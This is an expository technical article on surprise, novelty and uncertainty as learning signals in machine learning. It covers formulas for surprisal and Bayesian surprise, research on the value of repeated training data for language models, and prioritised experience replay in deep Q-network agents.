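# Novelty and entropy as learning signals: how agents prioritise surprising experience, and the risks

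## What surprise, novelty, entropy and uncertainty measure

Many learning systems seek out, store, revisit or train harder on events that they predicted badly or were unsure about, and spend less effort on events they already predict well. Engineers use this weighting in reinforcement learning (where a program learns by trial and error to collect reward), language model training, and memory systems that must choose what to keep.

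*Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) traces the idea to animal psychology. An animal that has learned to expect a shock after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light, perhaps because the shock no longer surprises it. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner built a model around the principle that "organisms only learn when events violate their expectations". On each trial the model moves an expectation V towards λ, the level that the outcome supports, in proportion to the gap λ − V, so learning stops when the gap is zero.

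Researchers have since used the word "surprise" for many other quantities. The definitions matter because agents that favour different quantities can behave quite differently.

### The learning loop

An agent is a system that observes, acts and learns from the results. At each step it is in some state, such as a board position or a camera image. It takes an action, receives a reward (a number that scores the result) and moves to the next state. State, action, reward and next state together make one transition, the basic unit of experience. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Its value estimate, V(s), is a forecast of the total reward it will collect from state s onwards, with later rewards counting for less. Learning adjusts the policy, the value estimate and often a model that predicts what comes next.

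Agents often use a transition more than once by storing it in a replay buffer, a store of past experience that the training procedure samples from later. *Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical schedule. The agent acts for a fixed number of steps and adds each one to the buffer. The program then samples from the buffer several times and updates its networks on those samples, and the cycle repeats.

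A designer can favour some experience at four points in this loop. The policy can steer the agent towards unfamiliar states, which changes what it collects. The memory can keep some transitions and drop others. The sampler can replay some stored transitions more often than uniform sampling would. The size of each update can vary, so that some examples change the model more than others.

### The formulas

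Suppose the agent's model gives probability p(y | x) to an outcome y in situation x. The surprisal of that outcome, also called Shannon surprise, is minus the logarithm of its probability:

S(y) = −log p(y | x)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. An outcome the model gave a probability of 1/2 has one bit of surprisal, an outcome it gave 1/8 has three, and an outcome it gave 1 has none.

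Entropy is the surprisal the model expects on average, before anything has happened. Multiply the surprisal of each possible outcome by its probability and add up:

H = −Σ p(y | x) log p(y | x)

A model can have low entropy and still run into enormous surprisal, when it is confident and wrong.

Novelty compares an experience with the record of past experience, and the simplest version just counts. Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty is not surprise*, used this formula in an environment with 11 states, where C(s) is the number of visits to state s and t the total number of steps so far:

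N(s) = −log [(C(s) + 1) / (t + 11)]

The added 1 and 11 are equivalent to one imaginary visit to every state at the start. A state visited five times in the first five steps has a novelty of about 1.4 bits. If it still has only five visits after 500 steps, its novelty rises to about 6.4 bits, because those visits are a much smaller share of the total.

Bayesian surprise measures how far an observation moved the agent's beliefs. Let θ stand for whatever the agent is trying to learn, and π(θ) for its prior belief, a probability for each possible value of θ. An observation y turns this into a posterior belief π(θ | y). Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

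B(y) = Σ π(θ | y) log [π(θ | y) / π(θ)]

Bayesian surprise is the logarithm of the factor by which an observation changed each hypothesis's probability, averaged over the hypotheses under the new belief. Barto and colleagues point out that a prediction error drives learning, whereas Bayesian surprise is a result of learning, because an agent can compute it only after updating its beliefs.

The temporal-difference error, or TD error, concerns reward alone. It is the reward just received, plus the discounted value estimate of the next state s′, minus the value estimate of the state the agent left:

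δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ = 0.9 and the agent valued its old state at 10, then received a reward of 1 and moved to a state it values at 8, the TD error is 1 + 0.9 × 8 − 10 = −1.8. The error is negative because the outcome was worse than the agent predicted. Methods that use the TD error to measure surprise usually ignore its sign.

Surprisal, Bayesian surprise and TD error can be calculated only after an outcome is observed, whereas entropy is a property of the prediction. Count-based novelty needs no prediction. Xu and colleagues assign it to a state, and assign surprise to the transition that led there. An agent can use any of these measures to rank its memories, but when deciding where to go next it has only forecasts. Its forecast of surprisal is entropy. Its forecast of Bayesian surprise is the expected information gain, the amount by which it expects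 the next observation to reduce its uncertainty about θ.

### Two coins and two kinds of uncertainty

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance and can be removed by more information, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the process itself. In the paper's example, someone who knows no Swahili may be exactly as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as they are about the result of a coin toss, but a dictionary can remove only the first uncertainty.

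Two coins can show the difference in numbers. The agent knows that coin A is fair. Coin B came from a machine that set its chance of heads somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and nobody has tossed it yet. The chance that coin B lands heads, averaged over all possible settings, is also 1/2. Both coins are then tossed, and both land heads.

| | Coin A (fair) | Coin B (unknown bias) |
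|---|---|---|
| Entropy before the toss | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Surprisal of the head | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Bayesian surprise of the head | 0 | 0.28 bits |
| Chance of heads on the next toss | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Entropy and surprisal are the same for both coins, but only the toss of coin B taught the agent anything. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* expresses the surprisal of an observation as the sum of its Bayesian surprise and the uncertainty that remains under the updated belief. This sum is 0 + 1 for coin A and 0.28 + 0.72 for coin B.

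The same sum is the most widely used formal definition of the two kinds of uncertainty. Total entropy is the epistemic part (expected information gain, 0.28 bits here) plus the aleatoric part (the average entropy the agent would face if someone told it the bias, 0.72 bits). *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that researchers read too much into this definition, because with finite data the "aleatoric" term is only an estimate of the uncertainty that would survive unlimited data, and it can be a bad one. Coin B supports this, since all of the uncertainty was removable if the machine happened to make a coin that always lands heads, and none was if it made a fair coin. The 0.72 bits is an average over coins the agent considers possible, so it describes the agent's beliefs at least as much as the coin.

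They also deny that entropy is the right measure of uncertainty for every purpose. The loss for a wrong answer determines the right measure, which is entropy for the logarithmic score and variance for squared error.

Whether uncertainty is irreducible depends on what the agent can observe. More data of the same kind will not remove aleatoric uncertainty, but a better sensor might. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two classes of data points that overlap when plotted on one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the same point about measuring additional features.

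### Where the measures part company

Novelty and surprise can occur separately. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a flatmate sends the fridge away for repair and says so beforehand, so the kitchen without its fridge is novel but not surprising. Barto and colleagues give the opposite case, a driver who presses what seemed to be the unlock button and finds the car locked. A locked car is familiar, but it contradicts the driver's prediction. A rare event is not always novel either. Something that happened once, years ago, may be assigned a very low probability of happening again and still be instantly recognisable when it does.

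A familiar situation can also stay surprising indefinitely. Every toss of coin A has one bit of surprisal, even the thousandth, so an agent that seeks surprisal will keep watching the tosses. The best-known example of this trap is a television showing static. Le and colleagues respond by measuring the novelty of the surprise itself. Their memory network stores past prediction errors, and the agent gets little reward for an error that the network can reconstruct, however large the error is.

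High surprisal can leave beliefs unchanged for another reason. Suppose the agent is choosing between two models of the world and observes something that is very unlikely under both, and equally so. The surprisal is large, but the observation does not help the agent choose between the models, so the Bayesian surprise is close to zero, as Barto and colleagues note.

TD error measures only how wrong the agent's prediction of reward was. If a robot expects to enter one corridor but finds itself in another of equal value, surprisal may be very high while TD error is zero.

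Xu and colleagues studied how novelty and surprise differ in their effects on human behaviour. Twelve participants searched a maze of images for one goal image, choosing among four buttons at each image. Their first search took 118 clicks on average, while random clicking would have taken about 10,000. A model in which people seek novel states explained this search better than models in which they seek surprise or uncertainty. After five rounds, the experimenters secretly swapped two of the images. The model explained how fast people adjusted only when surprise raised the learning rate, so surprise affected how much people learned from each step, while novelty guided what they sought. However, the sample was small, and the maze favoured novelty-seeking because wrong clicks led back to the same few trap images, which left the images near the goal as the least visited.

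### How researchers have sorted them

*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) classifies 18 definitions in two ways, one of which is by how much of the agent's belief the calculation requires. Some measures, such as the unsigned TD error, require only a best guess to compare with what happened. Surprisal requires the probability of what happened. Bayesian surprise requires the agent's whole distribution over hypotheses, which makes it the hardest of these to compute for a large neural network.

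The other classification goes by meaning, and has four categories:

- prediction surprise, which covers surprisal and the various prediction errors;
- change-point detection surprise, which compares how likely the observation was under the agent's original prior with how likely it is under its current belief, to judge whether the world has changed;
- confidence-corrected surprise, which rises with the agent's confidence in the belief that failed;
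- information gain surprise, which covers Bayesian surprise.

Earlier authors had used a coarser split between "puzzlement" and "enlightenment", with only the information-gain measures counting as enlightenment.

Some of the 18 measures always rank outcomes in the same order. One minus the probability of the outcome, for instance, rises and falls with surprisal, so an agent that ranks its memories by either gets the same order. Squared prediction error also rises and falls with surprisal when the forecast is a bell curve of fixed width, which is partly why engineers often use prediction error as a stand-in. Bayesian surprise is not equivalent to surprisal in this way, and its definition varies. Modirshanechi and colleagues take the KL divergence from prior to posterior, the reverse of the formula given above, which gives a value of 0.44 bits instead of 0.28 for the first head of coin B.

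In *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025), published in the *INFORMS Journal on Data Science* in August 2026, Wang, Zeng and colleagues propose a more recent alternative to scoring single events. They object that the classical measures judge one observation at a time and show only how much surprise there was, not whether it was good or bad. They also object that Bayesian surprise becomes unresponsive after enough data, because one observation then hardly moves the posterior. Their example is the discovery of the J particle, whose unusually long life would barely have shifted beliefs based on all the particles measured before it.

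Their alternative starts from mutual information, I(x; y) = H(y) − H(y | x), the amount by which knowing an input x reduces uncertainty about an output y. Mutual information surprise (MIS) is the change in the estimate of this quantity when m new observations join the n old ones:

MIS = Î(n + m) − Î(n)

A large rise in estimated mutual information counts as "enlightenment", and a fall or little change counts as "frustration". Wang and colleagues define "large" by deriving a band within which the change should stay, with a chosen probability, if the system's true mutual information is constant. With 100 old observations, ten new ones and a 5% error rate, the band runs from about −0.39 to +0.67 bits. It is centred above zero because, under their assumptions, the estimate rises gradually as data accumulate, even when the system is unchanged.

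When the change falls outside the band, the agent checks which entropy changed. Less varied inputs suggest the agent keeps sampling the same region, so it explores more. If outputs have become harder to predict from inputs, there may be new noise or the process itself may have changed. The agent then splits its data into old and new sets, continues with both, and drops whichever set next shows the same kind of surprise. Wang and colleagues report that this policy beat policies based on the classical measures on synthetic problems and in a simulated pollution-mapping task.

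As they acknowledge, a rise in MIS does not always reflect learning. An agent that rushes into unvisited regions can raise MIS without confirming anything, and their policy slows the agent down when this happens. MIS also applies only where there are inputs to vary. Coin B has none, so its mutual information is zero whatever its bias, and an agent could learn that bias to three decimal places while MIS stayed at zero.

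## Why repeated familiar data teaches less each time

Each repeated measurement of the same quantity adds less information than the last, and in a simple case a formula gives the exact decline. Neural networks differ because they rarely learn everything they can from an example on the first pass, so how fast repetition loses value has to be measured experimentally. The rate differs between the stages of training a language model.

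### The value of one more measurement

Suppose someone wants to know the weight of a parcel and has only an unreliable scale. Their belief about the weight is a bell curve with variance v, which is their epistemic uncertainty. Each reading equals the true weight plus a random error with variance s², the aleatoric part. Bayes' rule gives the variance v′ of the belief after one reading:

1/v′ = 1/v + 1/s²

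A bell curve with variance v has entropy ½ log(2πev). The information gain is the fall in entropy, and the constants cancel:

gain = ½ log(v / v′) = ½ log(1 + v/s²)

*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula and uses it to choose which memories an agent replays. The table shows the formula's values when v starts at 1, for a good scale and a bad one. The values are in nats, which are based on natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

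| Reading | Gain with noise variance 1 | Gain with noise variance 100 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.35 | 0.0050 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.0049 |
| Tenth | 0.05 | 0.0046 |
| First hundred together | 2.31 | 0.35 |

The gain from each reading falls quickly on the good scale because each reading shrinks v. On the bad scale the gain starts tiny and barely falls, and the agent learns only as much from a hundred readings as from one reading on the good scale. The agent can therefore learn little from a measurement either because it already knows the answer or because the measurement is mostly noise.

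The gain is the same whatever number the scale shows. A bizarre reading has high surprisal, but it narrows the bell curve exactly as much as an ordinary one, because the formula takes the noise variance as known. A bizarre reading therefore cannot be evidence that the scale is broken. The formula also assumes that the parcel's weight stays constant. If the weight drifted, v would grow between readings and a familiar measurement would regain some of its value.

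Each reading must also have an independent error. A perfect Bayesian reasoner learns nothing from looking at the same reading again, because it used all the information in it the first time.

### Small errors produce small gradients

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The loss measures the model's error on an example, and the gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. Each training step moves the parameters slightly against the gradient.

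When the loss is surprisal, the gradient at the network's output is the probability the model gave each possible answer, with 1 subtracted for the correct answer. The error for the correct answer is −0.8 if the model gave it a probability of 0.2, but only −0.01 if the model gave it 0.99. Backpropagation computes the rest of the gradient by multiplying this output error back through the network, so well-predicted examples usually change the model very little.

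Computing a gradient takes about the same work whether it turns out large or small, which suggests drawing the uninformative examples less often. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, estimates the average gradient over all N examples from a random few. Suppose the sampler draws example i with probability qᵢ and multiplies its gradient gᵢ by the importance weight 1/(Nqᵢ). The estimate is then right on average for any choice of probabilities, as *Exploring Variance Reduction in Importance Sampling for Efficient DNN Training* (2025) shows, provided every example with a nonzero gradient has some chance of selection. Only the variance changes, and it is smallest when

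qᵢ ∝ ‖gᵢ‖

where ‖gᵢ‖ is the length, or norm, of the gradient.

If four examples have gradients that are the single numbers 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the average gradient is 0.3. Uniform sampling returns 0.1 three times out of four and 0.9 otherwise. The optimal rule draws the last example three quarters of the time and multiplies its gradient by ⅓. It draws each of the others one time in twelve and multiplies its gradient by 3. Every draw then gives exactly 0.3, so the variance is zero. Real gradients point in different directions, so some variance always remains.

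With reweighting, hard examples are drawn more often without gaining more influence. The rule gives a less noisy estimate of the same average, and *Not All Samples Are Created Equal* (2018) links lower variance to faster progress towards the best parameters at each step. The rule assumes that average training loss is the right goal, so it doesn't protect against duplicates or mislabelled examples. A large gradient, like high surprisal, also doesn't show that there is something to learn. Coin A is fair, and a model that correctly gives heads a probability of one half still has an output error of half a unit on every toss.

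The rule also takes a lot of computation. *Stochastic Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2014) points out that it needs the gradient of every example at every step. Anyone who had all those gradients could simply average them instead of sampling. Practical versions use approximations that need less computation. The method in *Online Importance Sampling for Stochastic Gradient Optimization* (2023) uses only the gradient at the output layer, which gives an upper bound on the norm of the full gradient. In classification tasks, it concentrates sampling near the boundaries between classes.

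### What a second pass over the same text is worth

Language models do most of their learning in pretraining, where they predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Developers traditionally showed them most of that text once. That is becoming harder. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold a year while web text grows by 3%. The obvious remedy is to train on the same text several times. Each full pass is called an epoch.

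Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, made the first large measurement of what this costs, with more than 400 training runs on models of up to 9 billion parameters. Their largest model, trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens, ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion. (Loss here means average surprisal on text held out of training.) They fitted a formula for the amount of fresh data that would do the same work as U unique tokens repeated R extra times:

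D′ = U + U R* (1 − e^(−R/R*))

The fitted constant R* was about 15, so each pass adds about 93% as much as the one before. Four epochs are equivalent to 3.7 epochs of fresh data, sixteen are equivalent to about 10.5, and no amount of repetition is equivalent to more than 16.

In this formula, repetition can become useless but never harmful. Muennighoff and colleagues knew this was wrong at the extreme, because some of their heavily repeated runs got worse midway through training. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) instead counts repeated tokens as fresh and adds a separate penalty for overfitting, which happens when a model learns details peculiar to its training text. In its simplest version, the penalty is proportional to R × N/U, where N is the number of parameters, so it is largest for large models with little data.

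They tested this by training the configuration that each formula predicted to be best. With 500 million unique tokens and the larger of two computing budgets, the 2023 formula gave 950 million parameters and seven epochs, while theirs gave 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. The model trained with their configuration predicted held-out text better.

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repetition more directly. They trained a model for several epochs, then looked up how much fresh data a model of the same size needed to reach the same loss in one epoch. For example, if four epochs on 1 billion tokens matched one epoch on 3.4 billion fresh tokens, then the 3 billion repeated tokens were worth 2.4 billion fresh ones, or 0.8 each.

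A second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 times as much as the same amount of fresh data at every training budget tested. In later epochs, the value of repeated data depended heavily on the budget. With 5 training tokens per parameter, the average value of a repeated token fell to zero or below by eight epochs, but with 300 it was still about 0.65. The value fell to one half after four or five epochs at small budgets and about ten at the largest. The models were small, mostly under 400 million parameters, and were trained without weight decay, a standard technique that limits overfitting by continually pulling parameters towards zero.

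Studies disagree about whether larger models tolerate more or less repetition, and Chai and Xiong attribute much of the disagreement to what each study held fixed. When every model trained on the same 1 billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to fewer than 4 for a 2-billion-parameter model. When the amount of unique data grew in proportion to model size, the best number of epochs on web text stayed close to 4.

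A conflict over training budgets is harder to settle. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) found that repeated tokens lose effectiveness as tokens per parameter increase, the opposite of Chai and Xiong's result. Qin and colleagues inferred the value of repeated tokens from a fitted formula. Chai and Xiong show that small fitting errors can badly distort such estimates where the loss curve is flat, so their direct measurements seem more trustworthy here. Those measurements also fit with *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025), which reports 100-epoch training runs on datasets of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens and finds that the larger datasets stay useful for more passes.

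How many times data can safely be repeated also depends on the kind of text. Chai and Xiong trained the same small model separately on seven sources and found that heavy repetition did more harm with lower-entropy sources, whose tokens are easier to guess from their frequencies alone. By 16 epochs, repeating computer code had become clearly harmful, while repeating books had not. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that repeating mathematical text worked fairly well, but results with Wikipedia text worsened sharply beyond two repetitions.

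The spacing of repeats had a surprisingly large effect. Chai and Xiong compared runs that went through the whole dataset several times with runs that repeated each chunk several times before moving on. The models saw the same text equally often, but repeating chunks in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Shuffling the order of the chunks within each epoch changed the loss by less than 0.01.

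Some of the harm from repeating data comes from the training recipe, so an example that is no longer useful under one recipe may still be useful under another. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay to ten times the usual strength cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%. Kim and colleagues, working with only 200 million tokens, found that their most oversized models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. They also averaged the predictions of several separately trained models, and estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match the combined method, even with unlimited computation.

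### Duplicates inside a dataset

Web text also contains accidental repetition, because many pages copy each other. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the harm in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* by reserving 10% of training for a pool of repeated documents and varying its size. A smaller pool meant more repeats of each document.

The damage was greatest when a medium-sized pool was repeated a moderate number of times. Repeating a large pool a few times was less harmful, and so was repeating a tiny pool thousands of times. For a model of 344 million parameters, the worst case was about 155 repeats of a pool of 4.5 million tokens. The model then did only as well as one trained without repeats on 67% of the computation, although repeated data made up only a tenth of its training data. Raising the loss by a few percent is enough to cause this, because at that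 stage each further improvement takes a lot of computation. Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a simple linear regression and suggest that it reflects a trade-off between fitting the repeated examples and fitting everything else.

In that experiment, replacing the repeats with new documents would recover the lost third. Muennighoff and colleagues tested two ways of cleaning real datasets, removing duplicates and filtering text by its perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts it. Both helped mainly on noisy datasets.

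Removing exact copies leaves documents with the same content in different words. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) compared the gradient from a document with the gradient from its translation. In weak models, the two were hardly more alike than gradients from unrelated documents, and sometimes less alike. In more capable models, they pointed in increasingly similar directions, so training on a translation repeated much of what the model had learned from the original.

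They express this as an effective number of examples. Let n be the number of documents, K the number of distinct meanings among them, and ρ the share of the gradient that depends on meaning and not on wording:

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

Suppose 10 million documents contain 1 million distinct meanings. For a weak model with ρ = 0.1, they are equivalent to about 5 million independent documents, but for a stronger model with ρ = 0.5, they are equivalent to only about 1.7 million. The formula assumes that documents with different meanings give unrelated gradients, and Kazdan and colleagues tested its effect on training only with exact copies. Still, the formula suggests that a dataset can become more redundant as the models trained on it improve.

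Pruning goes beyond removing duplicates by also deleting examples that the model already predicts well. The small gradients of these examples are a weak argument for deleting them. Importance sampling also draws them rarely, but it gives each draw a larger weight to keep the average gradient the same, whereas deletion changes that average. If later training damages a skill that the deleted examples would have corrected, the model can no longer train on them, even though their gradients would have grown again.

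### When repetition beats new data

An agent can see an example many times without learning it, because each update is small and may leave most of the error in place. Count-based novelty cannot measure this because it doesn't depend on the agent's predictions.

The clearest evidence that repeating data can work better than adding more comes from fine-tuning, the shorter stage after pretraining in which developers teach a model a particular behaviour. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained models on long step-by-step solutions generated by another model. With the number of updates held fixed, Olmo3-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on competition mathematics and graduate science questions after 128 passes through 400 solutions than after one pass through 51,200.

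One pass through the training data was not enough. After one epoch on 51,200 solutions, the model's top guess for the next token was right 76% of the time on a sample of its training data, and its average test score was 17%. After eight epochs on 6,400 solutions, those figures were 92% and 37%. With more repetition, test scores levelled off at about 39% as the model came to predict its training data perfectly. A smaller model's test score peaked at eight epochs and was less than half as high at 128.

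Much of the improvement came from models finishing more of their answers. Models trained for one epoch finished only 24% of their answers before hitting the length limit, compared with 89% after 32 epochs. Training on solutions with wrong final answers also worked about as well as training on correct ones. This suggests that repetition mostly taught the models how to structure and finish a long argument, using mathematics they already knew. Kopiczko and colleagues raise a similar possibility but leave the cause as an open problem.

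*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same advantage for repetition with a different model. With equal numbers of updates and equal batch sizes, the model scored 61.7% on a mathematics competition after eight epochs on 2,500 solutions, against 48.0% after one epoch on 20,000. It scored 66.0% after eight epochs on all 20,000, with larger batches and so eight times as much computation, so the extra examples still helped.

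On other tasks, new data works better than repeated data. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge of the AI company Baseten fine-tuned models on customers' tasks. They replaced a second pass over 5,000 examples with 5,000 new examples, and made equivalent swaps in longer runs. The loss on held-out examples fell in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average.

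The conflict is partly about which measure to use. In both studies, loss on held-out examples rose with heavy repetition while task performance held steady or improved. Kopiczko and colleagues judged by task performance, while O'Neill and colleagues based their advice mainly on loss and on the finding that models trained for many epochs became worse at following general instructions. The form of the answers also matters. *Zipping the Thought* (2026) found that repetition lowered accuracy when the training answers left their reasoning implicit.

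Repetition can also do damage that appears only later. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, trained three copies of a model on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems. The first was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and the second on 4,480 solutions once each. The third was trained on the same 579 problems as often as the first, but with a new solution each time. All three then solved about 95% of the test problems.

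Sheikh next trained each copy for one epoch on everyday instructions unrelated to mathematics. The copy that had seen repeated solutions fell to 86%, while the others stayed at about 95%. The third copy had revisited the same few problems without harm, so the cause was the repetition of identical text. Five further updates on reasoning restored nearly all of the skill, which shows that it had not been erased. Doing the new training in a fresh set of add-on parameters, rather than in those that held the reasoning training, prevented the drop. The size of the effect varied almost fivefold between runs of a harsher test, so only its direction is well established.

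Mixing the original solutions, which the model had already seen about eight times, into the later training also helped. When they made up 6.25% of the data, the harm disappeared in a gentle version of the later stage and shrank by 46% and 89% in two harsh ones.

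## Prioritised experience replay: revisiting surprising memories more often

An ordinary replay buffer gives every stored transition the same chance of reuse. Prioritised experience replay more often reuses transitions whose value the agent predicted worst. In *Prioritized Experience Replay*, Schaul, Quan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2015) added the method to the company's deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that had learned to play Atari video games from screen images.

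DQN estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward it expects after taking action a in state s. Its TD error is therefore

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. The first two terms make up the target, the number that Q(s, a) should move towards. Because the target itself contains an estimate, DQN corrects one estimate with another, which researchers call bootstrapping. To keep the targets steady, DQN computes them with an older copy of its network, the target network, which it refreshes only occasionally.

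DQN's replay buffer holds the last million transitions. The agent samples 32 of them for every four new ones it adds, so it replays each transition eight times on average. Uniform sampling replays a transition the agent already predicts well as often as one it predicts poorly.

### The algorithm

Schaul and colleagues replace uniform sampling with the following loop:

1. The agent stores each new transition with the highest priority recorded so far, because it has not yet calculated a TD error for it.
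2. Every four steps, the sampler draws a batch of 32 transitions. It picks transition i, whose priority is pᵢ, with probability P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σₖ pₖ^α.
3. The program gives each drawn transition an importance weight wᵢ = (1 / (N × P(i)))^β, where N is the number of stored transitions. It then divides by the largest weight, so that no weight exceeds 1.
4. It calculates the current TD error of each drawn transition and updates the network, multiplying each transition's contribution by its weight.
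5. It resets the priority of each drawn transition to the size of the TD error it has just calculated. All other priorities stay as they were.

The exponent α controls how strongly priorities affect sampling. At α = 0 sampling is uniform, and at α = 1 a transition with twice the priority comes up twice as often. The exponent β controls how far the weights correct for uneven sampling. At β = 1 they correct for it completely, as in the gradient sampling described earlier, whereas a lower β leaves surprising transitions with some extra influence. Schaul and colleagues raise β gradually to 1 during training. They expected a small bias to matter little early on, when the policy and the targets are changing anyway.

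There are two ways to set the priority. In the proportional variant, pᵢ = |δᵢ| + ε, where ε is a small constant that gives even perfectly predicted transitions some chance of being sampled. In the rank-based variant, pᵢ = 1/rank(i), where the transition with the largest error has rank 1.

Suppose a buffer holds four transitions with absolute TD errors of 2.0, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, and that α = 0.6, β = 0.4 and ε is negligible. Raising the errors to the power 0.6 gives 1.516, 0.660, 0.251 and 0.251, which add up to 2.678. The first transition is therefore drawn with probability 1.516 / 2.678 = 0.566. Its importance-sampling weight is (1 / (4 × 0.566))^0.4 = 0.721, which becomes 0.487 after division by the largest weight, 1.480.

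| Absolute TD error | Draw probability | Normalised weight | Share of total influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.566 | 0.487 | 43.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.246 | 0.680 | 26.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.094 | 1.000 | 14.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.094 | 1.000 | 14.9% |

The last column is the draw probability times the weight, rescaled to add up to 100%. With β = 1, every share would be 25%. The largest error is 20 times the smallest, but the sampler draws that transition only six times as often because α is below 1.

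With the same α, the rank-based variant would draw the four transitions with probabilities of about 0.38, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.17. If the largest error were 200 instead of 2, these probabilities would not change, while the proportional variant would draw that one transition 95% of the time. Ranking protects against outliers, but it ignores how much larger one error is than another. The two variants did about equally well on most Atari games. Schaul and colleagues suspect this is because DQN clips rewards and TD errors to between −1 and 1, which removes outliers anyway.

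Schaul and colleagues give three reasons for drawing transitions at random instead of always replaying the one with the largest error. A transition with a small error on its first visit might never be replayed, a single unusual reward could dominate the sampling, and the network could overfit to the few transitions whose errors shrink slowly. Random draws can also be fast. The proportional variant stores priorities at the bottom of a binary tree in which each parent holds the sum of its children, so a draw from a million transitions takes about 20 steps. The rank-based variant added only 2% to 4% to the running time.

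### Early results

Schaul and colleagues first demonstrated the idea in an artificial environment called Blind Cliffwalk. It has a row of n states with two actions in each. The right action leads to the next state and the wrong one ends the attempt. The only reward is at the end of the row, so a random attempt succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ. They filled the buffer with every possible sequence of actions. The largest version had 16 states and produced 131,070 transitions, only one of which had a reward.

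Uniform sampling draws the rewarded transition once in 131,070 draws on average. Once the agent has learned from it, the transition before it has a large TD error, because it now leads to a state the agent values more highly. The value estimates then have to be updated back through the row in the same way, one state at a time. An oracle that always picked the transition whose replay would most reduce the total error needed exponentially fewer updates than uniform sampling. The oracle is unrealistic because it has to know the result of each update in advance, but both prioritised variants also learned far faster than uniform sampling. The environment suits the prioritised variants unusually well, because it has no randomness and only one reward, and the buffer already contains everything the agent needs to know.

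The Atari results made the method famous. Schaul and colleagues scored each game so that random play gets 0% and a human player 100%. Prioritising raised DQN's median score across 49 games from 48% to 106% and improved the score on 41 of them. They also tested a tuned version of Double DQN, a successor less prone to overestimating values. Its median across 57 games rose from 111% to 128% with the proportional variant, but only to 113% with the rank-based one. The proportional variant matched the best median performance of uniform sampling after 38% of the training time.

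These figures are imperfect evidence for the algorithm described above. The improvement from 48% to 106% came from an early version that lowered α to zero during training instead of using importance weights. The prioritised agents also used a quarter of the uniform agents' step size. The final score for each game came from a single training run, although Schaul and colleagues repeated some games eight times and still found clear differences.

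Two years later, *Rainbow* (2017) provided stronger support. It combined six improvements to DQN in one agent, then tested the agent with each improvement removed in turn. Removing prioritised replay or multi-step learning reduced performance the most, and the full agent beat the versions without them on 53 of 57 games. Multi-step learning puts the actual rewards from several steps into the target before adding an estimate, so information about a reward moves back several states at once. Rainbow predicts a whole distribution of future reward, and it set priorities by the KL divergence between the predicted distribution and the target instead of by the TD error.

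Many later agents kept the method. *Reliability-Adjusted Prioritized Experience Replay* (Pleiss, Sutter and Schiffer, 2025) lists 12 leading Atari agents, starting with Rainbow. Eleven use experience replay, and ten of those prioritise it, at least on Atari. The eleventh is DreamerV3, whose developers found that prioritising improved performance but left it out for simplicity.

### A mixed record

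Prioritised replay has not reliably helped other agents. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) describes a version of Rainbow that learns values for several discount rates at once. Prioritised replay hurt this version on four of ten Atari games, although it had helped the original Rainbow on three of those four. The new version set priorities by averaging the TD errors across discount rates, which may have been a poor choice.

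Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, found that multi-step returns were uniquely helpful in letting an agent benefit from a larger buffer. Other techniques helped little, even though a good method of picking out useful transitions ought to become more valuable when the buffer holds more old material.

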